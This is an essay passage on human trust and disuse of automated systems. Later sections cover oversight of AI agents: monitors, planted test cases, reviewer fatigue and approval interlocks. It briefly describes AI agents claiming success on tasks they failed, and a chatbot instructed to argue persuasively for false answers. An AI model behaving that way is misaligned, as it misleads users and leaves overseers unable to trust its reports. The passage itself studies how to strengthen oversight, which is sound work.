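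A signaller who steps in early also doesn't see what ARS would have done. But if she leaves it running elsewhere, she still sees it handle most trains, which can correct her opinion of it.

Fighter pilots may be quicker to switch a system off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16s began to carry in 2014, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. They also cite an earlier study in which one pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. That prediction doesn't show how often pilots have done so.

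The prediction is plausible, though, because very few pilots have ever needed the system, which made twelve rescues in about nine years. On nearly every flight it works correctly by doing nothing, while a pilot would notice a needless pull-up immediately. A pilot who judged the system only by her own flights might know of one mistake and no rescues, since she would have to learn about the rescues from other people.

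Switching the system off after one mistake could be reasonable if the mistake nearly caused a crash, but it would hardly be reasonable if the mistake was a needless pull-up that only spoiled a training exercise.

The system's designers gave great weight to avoiding this kind of annoyance. According to Hobbs and Li, the designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, which is similar to raising an alarm's threshold. Acting this late leaves less room for error in a real emergency, but if the system acted earlier, pilots might switch it off and lose its protection.

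### When nobody can read all the alerts

Public-health reviewers at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave up an alert system mainly because it overwhelmed them. The group monitors data on cases, hospitalizations and deaths for signs of outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tried a statistical method that raised an alert whenever a figure looked unusual compared with recent ones. The method produced tens of thousands of alerts a day for three reviewers.

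Reading 20,000 alerts at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, while three people working eight hours each have 24 between them. The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided partly by intuition and by what they had heard on the news. Manual inspection was their method for 120 weeks.

Besides producing too many alerts, the system treated slight and serious oddities alike, so reviewers didn't know where to start. When the alerts they opened were dull, they couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or whether someone had set the thresholds badly. More experience would not have settled this, because reviewers had no independent way of knowing what a good day's alerts should look like.

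Giving up the alerts was therefore sensible, but the manual review that replaced them worked poorly. Reviewers found only one or two notable events per session and missed important ones, especially in smaller regions. The benchmark for mistaken disuse doesn't include the loss from not having a better system, which was large in this case.

Joshi and colleagues then built a system that ranks the data by how far each figure is from its expected value. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand, and recorded up to 49 events in one session. The system's designers reported these results, and reviewers helped with the design. The speed figure counts recorded events, so it doesn't show how many the reviewers missed.

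Still, nobody required the reviewers to use the new system, and they kept using it after the evaluation. They had rejected another automated method for the same job, so their willingness to use this one counts against the idea that they disliked automation in general. Because of concerns about liability, a person had to verify all the system's output, which limited what it could do alone but did not discourage reviewers from using it.

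### Following an adviser that is always wrong

Students who discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot had the opposite problem. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people's willingness to follow its advice. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

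The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table gives the share who adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

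| Experiment | Participants' initial confidence in their final answer | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants. The third had 420, of whom about half had conversations and the rest saw a one-line hint. In the fourth, 140 people had an AI adviser and 123 had a human one.

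People adjusted to the adviser's record only when they received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong and the participants' own answer was always right, so following the adviser on that answer was a mistake. The 67% who followed the helpful adviser had reason to trust it, given its record, but they relied on it too much and gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The 21% figure is the better outcome, since seeing four wrong answers, with feedback on each, kept most people from accepting a fifth.

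Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up through good experiences. Much of their evidence supports this. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had a track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. The AI's figure was 90% after a helpful record, which was not a clear increase, and 55% after a mixed one.

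But the conclusion is a little too strong. In the third experiment, feedback lowered reliance on the unhelpful adviser from 48% to 21% and raised reliance on the helpful one from 38% to 67%. Good experiences seem to matter when people start with a firm opinion of their own. When they are unsure, nearly everyone follows the adviser anyway, so a good record can raise reliance only slightly. Even in the fourth experiment, a helpful record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% when the comparison allowed for how often the advice was true.

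### Trusting it little and following it anyway

In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the unhelpful adviser at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed its final advice. They had little confidence in their own answers, which makes this less irrational than it looks. People that unsure might easily change their minds even without an adviser, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would switch by chance.

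Learning slowly from errors would produce similar behaviour. Suppose a participant updates her estimate of the adviser's accuracy by the delta rule, starting at 0.80 with a learning rate of 0.1. After four errors her estimate is still 0.52. Participants were right about half the time on their own on these questions, so she would have no strong reason to prefer her own answer. With a learning rate of 0.35, her estimate would fall to 0.14, and she should do the opposite of what the adviser recommended.

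The difference between the first and third experiments fits the view that people compare the machine with themselves. In both, participants saw the adviser make four errors and learned of each one. Among those who were unsure of their final answer, 61% gave it up, compared with 21% of those who were nearly certain. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how often the final advice was correct, but confident people were harder to persuade in all four of them.

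Noticing errors didn't necessarily lead people to distrust the adviser. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, people who disagreed with the unhelpful adviser gave in 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the helpful one. They resisted some of its false claims without any feedback, and afterwards said that it had been wrong more often. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed it just as readily. They may have been sure enough to keep an answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

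This suggests that the hot stove effect needs qualifying, because it assumes that people who overrate a system discover their mistake by using it. They do when a scheduling program wastes an hour of their morning, but when the results of advice arrive months later or never, they can keep following bad advice without having a bad experience.

A chatbot can also argue for its answer, unlike an alarm or a route-setting system. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants in the final round, while a message that only stated that an answer was correct persuaded 17%. When people were unsure, the arguments worked almost as well for false answers as for true ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points with people who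 were 90% confident.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. People were more likely to end up agreeing with an AI adviser if it flattered them in its first message. The experiments didn't assign flattery at random, though, so it may not have caused the agreement.

Several features of these experiments probably made overreliance more likely than it would be at work. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. The researchers had instructed the AI to defend its assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even when that answer was false. Most software at work is not instructed to do this, although it can still give wrong answers in confident language.

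### Doctors who reject correct advice

People who know more about a task may lean towards disuse even when they receive feedback. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason had 20 doctors diagnose 30 patients each from written descriptions of symptoms. The doctors gave a first diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

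Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust in it was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. Low trust therefore went with under-reliance and high trust with over-reliance, but under-reliance was much more common.

That doesn't make the doctors too distrustful overall. They were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI 71%, so a doctor who always kept her own diagnosis would have done slightly better than one who always followed the AI. She could have done better still by following it selectively, because its stated confidence matched how often it was right. A diagnosis given with 95% confidence deserved serious attention, while one given with 55% confidence was usually less likely to be right than her own.

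Srinivasan and Thomason also tested laypeople on science questions, with one AI that stated its confidence accurately and another that overstated it. Across these two groups and the doctors, trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer at between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures are not directly comparable with the average of 0.15 in Patton's collection of studies, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by the trust rating given just before them and compared the groups' average rates of switching. Averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions, which makes the correlation much higher.

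The link could also reflect differences between doctors. Those who distrusted the AI throughout would have made many of the low-trust decisions, and they might have rejected its advice for other reasons, such as high confidence in their own judgement. To show that a fall in trust causes rejection, researchers would need to change doctors' trust while keeping the quality of the advice the same.

A much larger body of research suggests that health professionals have long made too little use of algorithms. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) describes how Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies comparing algorithms' predictions about health with those of clinicians. The algorithms did better in 64 studies, about equally well in another 64 and worse in eight. Even so, clinicians didn't widely use them.

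Judged on accuracy alone, this disuse was a mistake in about half of the comparisons. In most of the others, clinicians lost nothing by relying on their own judgment, except any time the algorithm would have saved. The comparisons don't show why clinicians didn't use the algorithms. Many may never have had one available, which would be a different problem from distrust.

### What decides the direction

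Feedback can increase reliance as well as reduce it. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first made their predictions alone, as a percentage, and then revised them after seeing those of an AI that was generally more accurate than people. Some participants learned the real outcome after each revision. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

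$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final prediction} - \text{first prediction}}{\text{AI's prediction} - \text{first prediction}}$$

Suppose someone first predicts 30% and the AI predicts 70%. If she moves to 50%, the weight is 0.5. If she moves past the AI's prediction to 80%, it is 1.25, and if she moves away from it to 20%, it is −0.25.

Feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both of the study's experiments. Explanations of how the AI reached its predictions had no reliable effect. So seeing outcomes led people to rely more on a good adviser, as feedback also did in the third chatbot experiment.

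Feedback also made people's responses more extreme. The share of predictions that moved away from the AI's advice rose from 3.17% to 6.57%, and the share that went past it rose from 8.48% to 21.34%. People were especially likely to move away after following the AI had left them further off than their own first prediction. This resembles the strong reaction to the latest outcome in the vessel experiments, and helps explain why feedback improved accuracy only slightly in one experiment and not clearly in the other.

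Whether people rely on automation too little or too much therefore seems to depend partly on which outcomes they see. A pilot would feel every needless pull-up but will probably never be rescued by the system, so her experience can make it look worse than it is. A student who accepts a chatbot's false answer and never learns the truth has no reason to trust the chatbot less. People who see neither successes nor errors are likely to keep relying on a system as much or as little as they did at first. For the students that meant following the AI, while a clinician who has always relied on her own judgement may continue to ignore it.

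The timing of feedback also matters. The speed-dating participants learned each result before making their next prediction, but a doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. By then she may have treated hundreds of other patients and received an updated version of the software, so she can learn little from the feedback about the system she is using now.

Whether distrust turns into disuse depends on how free people are to stop using the system. Delphi's reviewers could ignore their alerts and did so. Signallers have more choice, because they can take over one train and leave the rest to ARS, and they rarely abandon it altogether. The students had to talk to their adviser before giving a final answer, so even an unhelpful adviser had another chance to persuade them. When an organisation makes the decision, individual trust may hardly matter. After Washington's Metro suspended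 automatic driving in 2009, even an operator who still trusted the system had to drive by hand.

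## Designing human oversight of AI so that distrust can be tested

People who oversee an AI system can stop using it, or they can stop paying attention to the automated monitor that checks it. A doctor who stops opening a diagnostic program loses a source of advice, but when an engineer stops reading a monitor's flags, a safeguard is lost. Other people may not notice, because the monitor is still running.

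A usage log will show that doctors have abandoned the program, but a dashboard that counts flags looks the same whether or not anyone reads them. A manager therefore also has to record which flags people opened and what they did next.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. AI agents often go through the flags first and may pick out the right 50, so the small number of human reviews isn't evidence of distrust. But the safeguard then depends on how well the agents choose. If 20 of the 100,000 flags were serious and people instead read 50 at random, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one serious flag.

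Each explanation of why distrust lasts suggests a remedy, and each remedy has a cost:

| Why distrust may last | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer no longer sees how the system performs | Shadow mode and scheduled retests | Someone has to establish the right answers |
| Outcomes arrive late or never | Prompt feedback | Extra investigations |
| One bad task colours her view of the rest | Separate records for each task and version | Less data in each record |
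| She notices errors more than successes | Planted cases with known answers | Extra work and surveillance |
| Most alerts aren't worth reading | Fewer, better alerts | Real events may go unread |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases, but nobody acts on its output. The overseer decides as usual, and later somebody compares both sets of answers with the truth.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes software that checks content quality for a company. One module examines cases from an audit that the software wrongly let through and sorts them by cause, such as a badly calibrated score or an unclear policy, without changing any live decisions. The module is meant to improve the software, and its records would help a distrustful overseer only if someone showed them to her.

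The overseer should record her own answer before she sees the system's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. It also allows a fair comparison between her answers and the system's. Someone must then find out the correct answer in every case, including those where she took no action. De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that checking only the cases where the overseer acted can keep a careful person doubting a machine that performs better than she does.

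Shadow mode works better for systems that give advice than for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent proposes to edit a file but isn't allowed to make the edit, its next step has no result to build on. Testing the whole task requires copies of the files and tools that the agent can use without doing harm.

### How long a retest takes

Suppose again that an aid is right in 85% of yes/no cases and an overseer who has stopped using it is right in 75%. Only the cases where they disagree can show which is more accurate. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the aid is right in 65% of those.

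If $s$ is the share of disagreements in which the aid is right, the number of disagreements needed to show that it is better is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{s - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 gives an aid no better than the overseer about a 5% chance of passing the test, and the 0.842 gives an aid as good as the one in the example an 80% chance. For this aid, $n$ is about 63. Reaching that number takes about 195 cases, so the retest lasts nine months at five cases a week.

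The length depends heavily on how much better the aid is:

| Aid's accuracy (overseer 75%) | Cases in which they disagree | Aid right when they disagree | Disagreements needed | Cases needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 57% | 301 | 860 | Over 3 years |
| 85% | 32.5% | 65% | 63 | 195 | 9 months |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 23 | 77 | 15 weeks |

An overseer who gives up a slightly better aid may therefore never learn of her mistake from her own cases, though she also loses less by it. The calculation assumes that her errors and the aid's are independent. If she and the 85% aid find the same cases hard, they will disagree less often, but the aid will be right in a larger share of the disagreements. If they disagreed in 20% of cases, the aid would be right in three-quarters of those, and the test would need only about 115 cases.

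An organisation can shorten the test in several ways. Five overseers with five cases each would finish in about eight weeks, although the result would compare the aid with their average. The organisation could also use old cases with known outcomes, provided the overseers' original answers are on record and the aid didn't learn from those cases. Even with new cases, it needs the correct answer only for the 63 or so disagreements, because cases on which the overseer and the aid agree can't show which is more accurate.

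Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do their task without AI to keep up their skills. The overseers' decisions in those cases could also be compared with the AI's to retest whether distrust of it is justified.

The organisation should schedule the test in advance, because someone who distrusts a system has little reason to arrange one herself. It should also decide beforehand what result would bring the aid back into use. If people check the totals every week and stop as soon as the aid appears better, an aid that is no better will pass a test at the 5% significance level more than 5% of the time.

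A 5% test also puts the burden of proof on the aid. After 20 disagreements, or about 12 weeks, the 85% aid has an 89% chance of being ahead of the overseer, and if nothing else favours either of them, whichever is ahead is the better one to rely on. Waiting for stronger proof makes sense if the aid's errors could kill someone, but it may do more harm than good if they would only cause a little rework.

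### Separate records and prompt feedback

Judging a system by one overall record can make it look worse at some tasks than it is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested programs that look for faults in scientific papers. On clean papers, a panel judged 3% of the leading systems' general objections false, compared with 30% of their mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An author who stopped using such a program because of its false mathematical objections would also lose its general objections, which are nearly always defensible.

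However, each record fills slowly. If an overseer has five kinds of task and each needs 195 cases, the full retest takes 975, or almost four years at five cases a week. A new version of the software may arrive long before then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises repeating an evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes.

A bank of old cases with known answers makes it practical to test distrust of an AI system, since a new version can work through them overnight. The overseer's own scores on those cases remain useful when the software changes. But the bank will slowly stop resembling current work, so it needs new cases from time to time.

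The evidence for feedback on current cases is stronger. Continuous feedback ended disuse in Dzindolet and colleagues' research, and Jones and colleagues' participants adjusted to a chatbot's record only when they learned the correct answers. However, *Adjust for Trust* points out that most real settings don't provide prompt feedback. People may then judge the AI by their confidence in their own answers, so an overseer who is confident but wrong would see a correct objection from the AI as another error.

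An organisation can pay investigators to check a random sample of a monitor's flags promptly. If the monitor raises 500 flags a week, they could settle 25 of them within a day and tell the overseers what they found. After four weeks, the overseers would know the results of 100 flags. The sample has to be random, because if investigators chose flags that looked serious, the monitor would seem more accurate than it is.

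### Planted cases

An organisation can also plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries. They suggest planting errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and treating misses as a sign that she needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest giving the agent tasks it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure.

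Planted cases can show where a safeguard has failed. Suppose an organisation plants 40 dangerous actions, the monitor flags 36 and the overseers respond to nine. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions, but the organisation stops only 22.5% of them. The overseers' failure to respond would not show up in a report on the monitor alone, or in a policy document stating that a person reviews every flag.

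The planted cases should include safe actions as well as errors, because otherwise an overseer who blocks everything would score perfectly. A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate of how often an overseer catches errors. If she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Estimating a rate of 75% to within ten percentage points takes about 72 planted errors.

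When real events are rare, planting test events may also make alarms more rewarding to answer. In the base-rate example, 99 of 1,098 alarms were true, or 9%. If 100 events are planted and the detector catches 99 of them, 198 of 1,197 alarms are worth answering, or 17%. An overseer who matches her response rate to that percentage would then answer alarms for about 16 of the 99 real events instead of nine. This works only if she can't recognise the planted events, since she might otherwise answer only those. She should know that some cases are tests, or she will overestimate how common the danger is.

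Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but don't test them. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim for it. For example, an overseer whose bonus depends on catching planted cases has reason to learn how to recognize them.

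### Sending people fewer alerts

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms for every million such actions, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. People can't read that many carefully, so it may be better to send them only the alerts most likely to be real.

Better ranking of cases for human review can help considerably. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies AI agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. For the same amount of review, a simple detector found four to eight times as many of these cases as the strongest AI judge in the comparison. When the detector flagged 10% of the agents' runs, half of its flags were correct, which gives an overseer good reason to keep checking them.

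The gains are smaller where errors are harder to recognise. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8% of comments contain one. In a simulation, someone who read the three most suspicious comments about each paper found an error for only 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one, compared with 29% when an AI model judged each comment as a whole.

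Ranking alerts can create selective feedback, because nobody finds out whether the low-ranked ones were real. Reading a few of them at random guards against this. If someone reads five a week for a year and finds no real ones among the 260, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% are real. With 1,000 low-ranked alerts a week, that could still mean 11 real ones. Ranking alerts is also safer than deleting them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes this approach and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force.

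Another option is to restrict the AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that would decide when an agent's action needs a person's approval. The agent couldn't trigger, suppress or get around these requests. The agent's mandate would govern how often they occur, and too many requests would narrow what the agent may do or require a second person to approve its actions. Each approval would be recorded under the approver's name, making careless approvals traceable. The paper acknowledges that the interlock can't control how well the approver thinks.

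### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what happens to safety when a tired person has to review too many actions. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly hard cases. By his own judgement, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never go ahead. An AI model or fixed rules gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the rest to a person.

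Turan set the cost of automatically allowing a forbidden action at 50 times the cost of sending a safe one for review. If reviewers never make mistakes, the cheapest policy with these costs is to send them almost everything. He then assumed that a reviewer tires. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

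where $C$ is the number of reviews she can do before her attention slips. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send her:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
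|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer actions is safer in Turan's study because each review of a harmless action uses up attention needed for a later, dangerous one. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and he says the result follows directly from that assumption. To test how far reviewers agree about risk, he also used simulated reviewers, with an AI model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict one. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

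In the model, one reviewer also works through all the actions without a rest. Suppose each reviewer's capacity is 50 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list. On the same curve, one person reviewing all 125 actions misses about 36% of the dangerous ones, while two people splitting them equally miss about 3%. That is a far bigger improvement than any threshold in the table achieves. So the model supports limiting each person's load, but not necessarily reviewing fewer actions. An organisation that can't afford a second reviewer has a better reason to raise the threshold.

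*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists overloaded oversight among the ways that systems of AI agents can fail. Evidence from real reviewers is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes in public software projects. They ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time. From the least experienced tenth to the most experienced, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

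Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably approving the agents' code out of habit under a growing workload. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But all four main agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, more approvals would be correct. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely, but checking a reliable system less is a sensible way to save time, and better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Planting errors in the code could settle the question by showing whether reviewers still noticed faults.

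### Bad advice early on

An AI system that learns which advice works best has to try several kinds, and the bad ones may reduce the user's trust. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, model this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown. In their model, an algorithm recommends an option, and the user follows it with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise she chooses for herself.

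Her trust follows the Beta model, with the totals for successes and failures both starting at 1. Each recommendation she finds acceptable counts as one success, and any other counts as one failure. If the first 18 recommendations are all unacceptable, her trust falls from 50% to 5%, and it takes 18 acceptable ones to bring it back to 50%.

A standard algorithm can do very badly with such a user. It favours options that might turn out well, so at first it recommends many that it has little data on. She loses trust in it, and by the time it has identified the best option, she no longer follows its advice. Cai and Zhang prove that in some cases the total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions. If everyone followed the algorithm's advice, the loss would grow roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many decisions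 would roughly double it.

Their algorithm first recommends each option many times and infers from the user's compliance which ones she finds acceptable. It then explores only those, so her trust keeps rising. Once there are enough decisions, its loss grows at the slowest possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations with ten options, the algorithm kept trust high after the first stage, while trust in the standard algorithm fell almost to zero.

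No people took part, and the first stage is far too long for most human users. With two options and 10,000 decisions, the published formula uses about 8,800 of them to find out what the user accepts. Mathematicians often choose the constants in such formulas to make a proof work, so a practical version might need fewer decisions for this stage. It is more realistic to do this exploration in shadow mode, before the advice affects anyone.

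The model also makes the user's trust depend on whether she finds a recommendation acceptable, not on whether it pays off. Cai and Zhang assume that at least one of the best options is among those she accepts. If she wrongly rejects the best option, their algorithm will learn to stop recommending it.

### Responding to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason changed what people saw according to how much they trusted an AI. When a participant's trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI's answer came with an explanation supporting it. When trust was above 8, the answer came with reasons it might be wrong.

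In one of the experiments in *Adjust for Trust*, people answered science questions with help from a real language model. There were 30 participants in each group:

| Measure | Same display throughout | Display adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

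The figures cover questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors who received the supporting explanations at moments of low trust also rejected correct advice less often. Showing explanations all the time was less useful and made doctors' decisions less accurate. A message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing nothing extra, didn't help people who distrusted it.

The comparison is not quite a fair test. The display can affect later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people, or from harder questions, than those in the other. The comparison also relied on asking people to rate their trust after every question, which would soon become tiresome at work. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions instead, their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings, and none of their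 methods identified moments of low trust well.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had already built a system that estimated trust without ratings. A robot advised participants as they searched buildings for gunmen. The system estimated each person's trust from whether they followed the advice, and their workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose how much to show them next: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a sensor reading, or both of these with seven thermal images from inside the building.

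Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people and tested the system on another 197. People made the best decisions but responded most slowly when the system always showed the images, and they responded fastest when it gave only the recommendation. The adaptive versions fell in between on both accuracy and speed, so a designer could use them to balance the two.

In the fitted model, people with low trust rejected the advice 99.7% of the time and people with high trust followed it 97.9% of the time. "Trust" here therefore means little more than agreement with the advice. The system couldn't distinguish an operator who distrusted the robot from one who had looked at the images and correctly decided that its advice was wrong.

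### Whether more trust is the right goal

However, a system may deserve distrust, and bringing people back to it would then do harm. Akash and colleagues' robot is an example. It was right 70% of the time, and half of the buildings contained gunmen. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, while wearing heavy armour took seven. Without further information, the best policy was to wear heavy armour whatever the robot recommended. Anyone who trusted its recommendations completely lost an average of one second per building.

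Akash and colleagues rewarded correct and fast decisions rather than trying to maximise trust. When they gave correct decisions much more weight than fast ones, their system showed the thermal images to the people who seemed to trust the robot most. Rewarding agreement with the robot would have made people's decisions worse.

The same distinction applies to the other measures. A retest can confirm distrust or overturn it. If the aid in the earlier example were right only 70% of the time, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing a test with 63 disagreements. Cai and Zhang's algorithm would raise trust without giving the user any evidence that the advice was good. Explanations can contain real evidence, but Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot could also argue unsure people into wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using a model of someone's trust to manipulate them,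 and recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust.

A monitor may be poor enough that people are right to distrust it and stop using it, but the danger it was supposed to catch remains. If a retest shows that its flags aren't worth reading, the organisation has to replace the monitor or limit what the AI may do.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act's requirements, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

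The list names overreliance but not disuse, though disuse can also cause harm. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can harm a patient, and an overseer who ignores a monitor's correct flags may let a dangerous action go ahead. The omission is understandable, because accepting a wrong output can directly harm someone, while rejecting a correct one may seem to leave things as they were.

Some of the requirements could still help against disuse. An overseer who properly understands what a system can do will know when it is likely to do better than she would, and one who ignores every flag is not meeting the requirement to watch for anomalies. But overseers who override the system are not required to find out afterwards whether they were right.
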